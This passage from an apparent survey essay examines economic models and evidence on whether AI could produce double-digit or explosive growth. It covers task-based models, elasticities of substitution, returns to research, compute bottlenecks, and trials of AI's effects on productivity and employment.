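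Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar task formula. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did all the tasks that software now does, with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 18 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

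That 18 percent is very sensitive to the assumptions. The calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if the displaced workers sat idle. These workers are half of the workforce, so they would double the amount of the remaining human tasks if they all moved to them. The same formula would then give a gain of 48 percent. With GATE's elasticity of about 0.6, the gain would be 84 percent if the workers sat idle and 150 percent if they moved. Spread over five years, a gain of 150 percent is growth of 20 percent a year. Most of the apparent contradiction between "18 percent in total" and "20 percent a year" therefore comes from the elasticity, the assumption about displaced workers and the speed of automation.

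Jones and Tonetti's full model includes workers who change tasks and research that speeds up automation. They run it with two sets of numbers. In the first, based on American private business since 1950, the productivity of machines at a given task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Growth in income per person rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

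Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of all the feedback in a single number that works much like $m$. It is 0.95 in the business run and 2.06 in the computer run. Initial growth in the computer run is 4.2 percent, so the simple formula for the date of infinity gives about 23 years. The full simulation reaches infinity in about 40 years because weak links slow it down. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes more generally that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

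The historical basis for these runs is fragile. To find out when machines took over each task, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call this step a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

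Korinek and colleagues avoid the question of what drives AI progress by assuming a path for it. These are the main inputs to their three scenarios for 2030, with the resulting GDP:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the affected work that people or firms do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost reduction on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
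| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Each of the first three inputs is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the productivity gain depends roughly on their product, which is about sixteen times as large. Moderate disagreements about each input can therefore lead to completely different predictions about the economy.

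Research hardly matters in these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so an economy that is a third larger spends a third more on it. The extra ideas accumulate so slowly that, even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Any speedup in AI development caused by AI itself enters the model only through the assumed cost reductions. The model thus takes as an input the process that Ord and others try to explain, so the scenarios provide no evidence about whether it will happen.

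### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI is becoming far more capable but doubt that growth will follow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that nothing in standard growth theory rules out such growth, and that a textbook model for undergraduates can produce an explosion with innocent-looking numbers. Even so, they consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have put money on a related claim. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Their reason is that the explosive models depend on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

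1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology grow explosively.

The assumption about spending is another case of the weak-links problem. If people want childcare from a human, or houses on scarce land, they will spend a larger share of their income on these as everything else gets cheaper. Cyberattacks matter for a similar reason. Jones notes that when every link in a chain is essential, damaging just one can cause large losses.

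The assumption about buyers bears on a popular worry that workers who lose their wages can't buy what the machines make. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, another essay on Imas's blog, notes that none of the published growth forecasts is negative and that the papers behind them do not discuss a collapse in demand. In most growth models, the owners of machines buy or invest the output that workers cannot buy. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about saving, owners would not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. But these models assume that all output is sold, so they cannot show whether a slump in demand would interrupt that growth.

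Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while growth of 16.6 percent would make people 10 times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. Thinking in levels is a good check on forecasts of sustained growth but is less useful for a short burst. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 although GDP is only a third higher than it would be without AI.

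The best reply to Moll and Imas is that double-digit growth does not require all five assumptions. It doesn't require explosive technology, since GATE has no growth in total factor productivity and research adds almost nothing to the extreme scenario. That scenario doesn't require automation throughout the economy either. It has no advances in robotics, and AI does 30 percent of human work, all of it in offices and similar settings. The assumptions are also linked. If they were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be only 8 percent. The true probability would be higher, because AI that could quickly take over most office work would probably also take over much of research.

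This reply weakens the claim that all five assumptions are necessary, but the one about speed is still needed. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of human work and that people or firms used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The extreme scenario requires this last figure to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. Moll and Imas can reasonably say that firms rarely reorganise so quickly, and their opponents can reply that firms have never been able to hire workers this cheap and easy to copy. Growth theory can do little to settle this, because the speed of adoption is an input to these models.

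### Disagreements over inputs and over structure

Charles Jones produced the 2017 paper with Aghion, the slow and fast runs with Tonetti, and the three scenarios with Korinek. The results in these papers include growth of 2.5 percent in 2075, growth of 15 percent in 2030, and infinite income before 2060. Jones helped produce all of them, which suggests that much of the dispute is about the models' inputs.

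The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts Jones's model but rejects his examples of work that people will still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia at night. Its author expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and says the model should give much faster growth under that assumption. Whether such robots arrive by 2030 is an engineering question, and both sides could agree on what would count as an answer.

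Even a single model can produce very different outcomes when its inputs are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the task formula to AI research. AI progress can lower the computing power needed for each task, and it can increase the share of research tasks AI can do. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if both happen fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people hold research back, and if it only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. Almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome came from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient.

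Other disagreements are about the equations, and better measurement of the existing inputs would not settle them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) lists several objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks, but real companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself while the rest of technology stands still. It contains no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. It also treats $\lambda$ and $\phi$ as fixed, although AI might make old discoveries easier to combine and research easier to direct, which would raise both.

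The objection about aiming research at weak links seems especially important. Weak links slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model partly because nobody in it can focus on removing them. If companies could, the slow tasks might disappear much earlier, even with the same elasticity and history of automation. But the essay contains no model of this and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Some tasks may also stay slow however much companies spend on them, because they depend on physical limits, such as the maximum efficiency of a power plant, or on customers who want to deal with a person.

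The results also depend on whether some essential tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions in their business run. If machines eventually take over every task, growth becomes explosive. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth slowly climbs towards 19 percent a year. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

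## Can data from the past tell the models apart?

Economists have used past data to reject a growth theory before. In the early 1990s the leading models of innovation, by Paul Romer and others, implied that productivity growth is proportional to the number of researchers. In the research equation from the previous section, this is the case where $\lambda$ and $\phi$ both equal 1, which gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R$$

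Twice as many researchers should make productivity grow twice as fast, for as long as they keep working.

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) tested this prediction against historical data. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If productivity was growing by 2 percent a year at the start, it should have been growing by about 10 percent a year at the end, but its growth rate showed no upward trend. Japan had about 120,000 researchers in 1965 and over 400,000 in 1987, but its productivity growth fell.

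The test worked even though the data were poor. Jones compared American growth in 1880–1929 with growth in 1950–1987, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Data that noisy could not have detected a modest acceleration, but the theory predicted an enormous one. The theory also had no free parameter that could be adjusted to fit the result. If something else had held growth down, its effect would have had to grow exponentially, at just the right pace to cancel out the extra researchers. The flow of ideas across borders could not explain the result either, because the number of researchers was rising in all the countries that Jones examined.

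In a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones replaced the older theory with the equation with $\phi$ below 1, on which much of the AI debate now relies. It fits the post-war record because ideas get harder to find as the number of researchers grows. Other economists kept the older theory by assuming that a bigger economy has more products, which spreads its researchers more thinly. That version also fits flat growth, but it has different implications for AI. In Jones's model, a sudden, lasting jump in research effort raises growth only for a while, whereas in the other version it raises growth permanently unless the number of products catches up.

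Jones also tested and rejected models in which output is proportional to the stock of capital. In these models, an economy that invests a larger share of its income grows faster forever, but he estimated that the boost to growth lasts eight to ten years at most. The models fail for the past because machines have always needed workers, whose numbers did not keep pace. Full automation would remove that obstacle and make output proportional to the stock of machines. The models could therefore be true of a fully automated economy even if they are false for every economy on record.

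### Similar pasts, different futures

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the size of a parameter, and small differences in a parameter can be invisible in past data. Take the formula for output from two equally important inputs, machines and labour, and hold labour fixed. Suppose that one economist believes the elasticity of substitution is 1.11 and another believes it is 0.91 (10/9 and 10/11, to be exact). They would predict these increases in output:

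| Machines multiplied by | Output multiplied by, at 1.11 | Output multiplied by, at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,200 | 109 |

After a doubling, the predictions differ by about 1 percent of output, which is less than the likely error in any estimate of a country's stock of machines. After a millionfold increase, they differ by a factor of 84. With the lower elasticity, output can never exceed 1,024 times its starting level, while with the higher one it has no limit. A millionfold increase is conceivable, since computers have already improved by far more than that.

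An estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1 would count as precise in most of economics, but it would be compatible with both values. Jones could use rough data because the theory he tested made an extreme prediction about the period his data covered. The models here make very different predictions only for conditions that nobody has recorded.

### Why income shares don't settle it

Income shares seem to offer a way round this problem. In the example, doubling the number of machines raises their share of income from 50 to 51.7 percent if the elasticity is 1.11, and lowers it to 48.3 percent if the elasticity is 0.91. The direction of the change shows whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and statistical agencies publish income shares every year.

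Unfortunately, income shares also change when technology improves one input more than the other. Economists call this the bias, or direction, of technical change. Let $A_m$ be the productivity of each machine and $A_h$ the productivity of each worker. In the formula used here, the ratio of machines' income to workers' income is

$$\frac{\text{income of machines}}{\text{income of workers}}=\left(\frac{A_m\,m}{A_h\,h}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

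Data exist for the left-hand side and for the quantities $m$ and $h$. Nobody observes $A_m$ and $A_h$ separately.

Suppose that over some decades the number of machines doubles, the number of workers stays the same, output rises 2.85-fold and the machines' share of income goes from 50 to 51.7 percent. One explanation is an elasticity of 1.11 and technology that made every machine and every worker twice as productive. Another is an elasticity of 0.91 and technology that made each worker about four times as productive and each machine only 1 percent more productive. Both explanations match output, wages and the return on machines exactly, but they differ on whether output has a ceiling when machines become abundant.

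Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that this problem is general. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, call the result an "impossibility theorem". For any elasticity one picks at the observed points, some production function with that elasticity could have generated every price and quantity that markets in a single economy produce over time. More years of data do not help, because each year adds new unknown values of $A_m$ and $A_h$. An economist can recover the elasticity only by assuming something about how technology changes.

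Economists usually assume that technology improves smoothly. If $A_m$ and $A_h$ each grow at a steady rate, sudden movements in income shares must come from changes in the amounts of machines and labour, so those movements can be used to estimate the elasticity. In *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma tested this approach on simulated data with a known elasticity and identified conditions under which it recovers the correct value. Results from real data have been less clear. Stewart and Li applied a similar method to unusually consistent official statistics on Canadian business from 1961 to 2012. They could rule out an elasticity of exactly 1, but several combinations of elasticity and technical change remained plausible, and they could not clearly separate the two.

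Smooth progress is an awkward assumption for forecasts about AI, because people who predict explosive growth expect technology to stop improving smoothly and to favour machines much more than it has so far.

Economists can also get around the theorem, which concerns a single economy followed over time, by comparing firms that face different prices. But an economy can substitute capital for labour in ways that a single firm cannot, for instance when customers move from firms that use many workers to firms that use many machines. Published estimates still vary widely. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias (some results are more likely to be published than others) and for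 two choices of method.

In the simple formula above, unlimited machines could raise output 512-fold at an elasticity of 0.9, but by only 35 percent at 0.3. The corrected average therefore supports economists who expect weak links to hold growth back. This is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the machines in those 121 studies were tools that people operated, such as lathes and lorries. An AI system that does a whole job may replace a worker much more easily than a lathe does. The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays constant, which could stop being true well before machines become a million times more abundant.

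### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Past data might be more useful for measuring the return to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. In the research equation, the return is $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, which is above 1 exactly when $m$, the number that separates accelerating from slowing progress, is above 1. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, economists can estimate the return by dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort.

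Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, concluded that research productivity is falling everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, the number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while their productivity has dropped by a factor of 41, according to a summary by Stanford GSB (2017). Describing the finding in an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell said that research effort has had to grow three times as fast as productivity over the last century, which implies a return of about one third. If research on AI software had such a low return, AI systems that improved themselves would soon slow down.

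Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers. This is a good measure of how easily people find ideas only if ideas still raise output as much as they used to. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) dispute that assumption. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that a firm's research now raises its productivity more than it once did. But rivals' research has also become more effective, and makes each firm's innovations obsolete sooner. They argue that the stock of useful research therefore builds up more slowly, so research contributes less to growth even though ideas are no harder to find.

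In Trammell's example, getting the logistics of online shopping right was worth billions of dollars to Amazon's founder, but if people would otherwise have shopped at Walmart and been nearly as well off, much of that reward came from winning customers and added little to output. Rivalry explains the figure for chips less well, because density is a physical measurement and a chip does not become less dense when a competitor catches up. Rival firms may have duplicated each other's research, though, which would account for part of the increase in researchers.

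Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas directly by counting patents. They linked patents to nearly all American firms with employees, and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research typically got about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s it got about 4.8 percent more. But patents per dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market. Many earlier studies relied on these companies, so part of the earlier evidence that ideas are getting scarcer may reflect which firms researchers had data on.

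Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms can patent more without inventing more, and many good ideas never become patents. Fort and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has not weakened. Instead, the part of productivity growth that patents do not explain has fallen. Regulation, market structure or a slower spread of ideas between firms might be responsible. In the calculation by Bloom and colleagues, any of these would appear as a fall in research productivity.

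The economy-wide data fit all these explanations, because all of them imply more researchers and no faster growth. But the explanations have different implications for AI. If ideas are scarce, a million AI researchers would face the same scarcity. If rivalry is the problem, they might find plenty of ideas but mostly make each other's work obsolete. If regulation is the problem, the ideas might go unused until governments change the rules.

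### A million years of data

A much longer record seems to support the other side. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer examined estimates of world population going back a million years. For most of that time, better technology allowed more people to survive, and more people found more ideas. Trammell summarises the result as showing almost no sign that ideas were getting harder to find, since each doubling of the population doubled the percentage growth rate of technology. Jones rejected this same relationship using post-war data.

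People who expect explosive growth see this history as support for their view, because AI could restart the old feedback loop if copies of AI systems took the place of extra people. But the figures for the distant past are very rough, and Jones cites the same work by Kremer as consistent with a model like his own, in which $\phi$ is below 1.

Trammell once thought the contrast between the two periods showed ideas getting harder to find at an increasing rate, which would mean progress eventually stalls. He now thinks the comparison is misleading. Growth in the distant past meant supporting more people, while modern growth consists mainly of new and better products, which companies develop for profit. A change in what counts as growth could look like a change in how hard ideas are to find. This makes Kremer's data weak evidence about AI in either direction, since AI could both multiply the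 number of researchers and invent new products.

### Returns to AI research

Records of AI software look more relevant than either history, although they are shorter. Tadepalli collects estimates of the return to software research and adds a new one. A return above 1 means that each advance could speed up the next if AI did all the research and nothing else held progress back.

| Software studied | Central estimate | Range |
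|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All of these are well above the one third for the whole economy, which is some evidence that diminishing returns are weaker in software research. But four of the five ranges include 1, so they are consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

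Estimates of the return depend heavily on the growth rates assumed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a return of about 1 by assuming that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year while research inputs roughly triple, which makes the two growth rates about equal. Other estimates of the first rate range from a 1.5-fold improvement a year for small models to a tenfold improvement for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still tripled, those figures would give returns of 0.4 and 2.1.

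Cunningham and colleagues then ask how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without extra chips or people. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, and they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, which are hard to interpret. Technical workers in one survey reported a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, while one AI company reported about 4 times for its own staff.

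Dividing one growth rate by another also works only while progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect progress to stay steady if AI starts to accelerate its own development, so the method would become unreliable when people most wanted an answer.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

Even a high return to research might not produce an explosion, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, more research labour can make up for having fewer experiments, and self-improvement takes off when $m$ is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are. An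 explosion would then require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed team would keep speeding up ($\phi$ above 1), which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and examined how the labs responded as salaries rose relative to the price of computing. If labs minimise their costs, the elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when the relative price of labour rises by 1 percent. They estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour and computing power therefore looked like good substitutes, which would make an explosion possible.

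Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that useful experiments need more computing power as AI models grow, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. They measured computing power by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions about whether AI can rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

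The two results differ because the price of a unit of computing power fell sharply while salaries rose, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than salaries. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the relevant price is that of computing power, the growing share suggests that labs were replacing people with chips. But if it is the price of an experiment, labs seem to have kept paying for experiments because people could not replace them.

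Both estimates are less certain than their standard errors suggest. The higher one falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. Neither figure is clearly different from 1. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1, while the original estimate is above it.

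A more serious problem with the lower estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing. They assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 percent. The ratio of research to training computing is therefore one to three in the first source and nine to one in the second, though the two may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody outside the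 labs knows whether it did.

Later work has not produced a better estimate of the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu, writing later with Cunningham and colleagues, call their own earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli notes that estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and uses GATE's value instead of estimating a new one. In Tadepalli's simulations, the elasticity accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, but the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it cannot show how much that bottleneck matters.

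AI companies could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both. Best of all, a company could give randomly chosen teams different numbers of people and amounts of computing power. This would be expensive, but the results would not depend on guesses about past prices.

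## How far do experiments on today's AI carry?

Many studies of AI at work already use random assignment, though mostly in ordinary jobs and seldom inside AI companies. Their estimates are among the most credible in the economics of AI. But each one measures the effect of one tool on one kind of work, while the dispute about growth concerns far better tools and the whole economy.

### Trials in customer support and programming

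The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team got access at different times. The study used this staggered rollout for a difference-in-differences comparison of 5,172 agents and found that the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent. A cruder comparison that did not adjust for differences between agents gave 24 percent, probably in part because the agents who got the tool were already better at the job.

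Less skilled agents gained about 30 percent. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who did not. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so the estimate was about five years old when published. The strongest public models in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company could now consider letting AI handle whole conversations, but the 15 percent figure doesn't apply to that choice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that firms might eventually replace the agents, and that their study could not show effects on total employment or wages.

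A newer trial shows how much the measured effect of AI depends on the definition of output. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave some of its support agents an assistant built in 2023 on the company's own Qwen models. Agents with access finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. AI made the department more productive if output is measured by the number of chats per hour, but it may not have if output is measured by the number of problems solved for good.

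Programming matters more to the growth debate, because AI companies employ many programmers and AI can feed back into AI research partly by making them more productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR with 16 programmers. The programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks in total, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

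The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and even afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists surveyed by the researchers had predicted a 39 percent cut. The slowdown may be limited to experts working on code they know well. The programmers' misjudgment is a more general warning, because much of the evidence on AI and research speed is self-reported by engineers.

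METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For ten programmers from the first trial, tasks now took 18 percent *less* time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

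Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI does not correct for the tasks that programmers never submit. Suppose that AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60 percent on the other half. If the programmer submits only the first half, even a perfectly run trial finds a saving of 10 percent, although the average saving is 35 percent. The problem grows as AI improves, because working without it becomes more unpleasant. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or a return to fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. Fixed tasks would be easier to control but less like real work. Assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more programmers might refuse to join.

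Without a good trial, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Epoch AI tracked 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which a contributor produced an estimated 12 or more hours' worth of work rose from 7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That suggests a large speed-up, but nobody knows what the same people would have produced without AI.

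### Employment studies that disagree

A productivity gain isn't enough to predict what happens to jobs. If support agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13 percent fewer agents. But if the company offers more support because it is cheaper, it may need as many agents as before.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to follow several million US workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6 percent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that language models could help with. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less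 exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

They call this a description, not a causal estimate. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But two facts are hard to explain without AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace tasks instead of to support their own work.

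Danish data allow a more direct comparison because they record who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, chatbot users had fared almost the same as comparable non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects on pay or hours above 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

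This counts against the simplest version of the American story, in which firms buy AI and then stop hiring graduates, but it doesn't refute every version. A firm might hire fewer graduates because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because rivals with AI are taking its customers. Either would hide the effect in a comparison between adopters and non-adopters. The Danish data also end before coding agents became common.

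*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026) covers the later period better, though only for one occupation. It uses the fact that large firms buy software on schedules set in advance, which partly determine when a firm adopts an AI programming tool. Adopting firms wanted fewer entry-level programmers and a larger number of experienced ones. The customer-support trial, in which novices gained the most, might have suggested the opposite. A tool that makes beginners better at simple tasks can also lower the cost of those tasks so much that a firm needs fewer beginners. Even a well-identified effect on individual productivity can therefore mislead about whether hiring will rise or fall.

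Other recent results are mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI heavily is not clearly different from that at other firms. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, as they report in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. These findings can all be true if graduates who would once have become programmers are finding other work. How much of the change AI caused is still in dispute.

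### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

Acemoglu's forecast shows how economists get from such experiments to national productivity. He averaged a 14 percent gain from an early version of the customer-support study and a 40 percent gain from an experiment with professional writing, which gives a saving of 27 percent. He then multiplied this by three other numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets side by side:

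| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving from AI on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The first two of Acemoglu's numbers imply that AI changes tasks making up 4.6 percent of the economy. The other two imply that it cuts the total cost of those tasks by about 14 percent, because it saves on labour but not on offices and machines. Multiplying the two percentages gives the result.

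Charles Hulten proved the theorem behind this step in 1978. If $s_i$ is the share of total costs that goes to task $i$, and $c_i$ is the proportion by which that task becomes cheaper, then for small changes

$$\text{productivity gain}\approx\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

If a task accounts for 5 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5 percent, because doing everything as before now costs 0.5 percent less. The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in the formula. People could save more by shifting money and workers between tasks, but in an efficient economy the last dollar spent on each task is worth the same, so moving a few dollars adds almost nothing.

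The shifting matters much more when the change is large. With the task formula used earlier, and workers free to move, the exact gain in this example is 0.52 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.56 percent at an elasticity of 2. If tasks making up half of all costs instead become 99 percent cheaper, simple multiplication gives a gain of about 50 percent, but under the exact formula output more than triples at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises about fiftyfold at an elasticity of 2.

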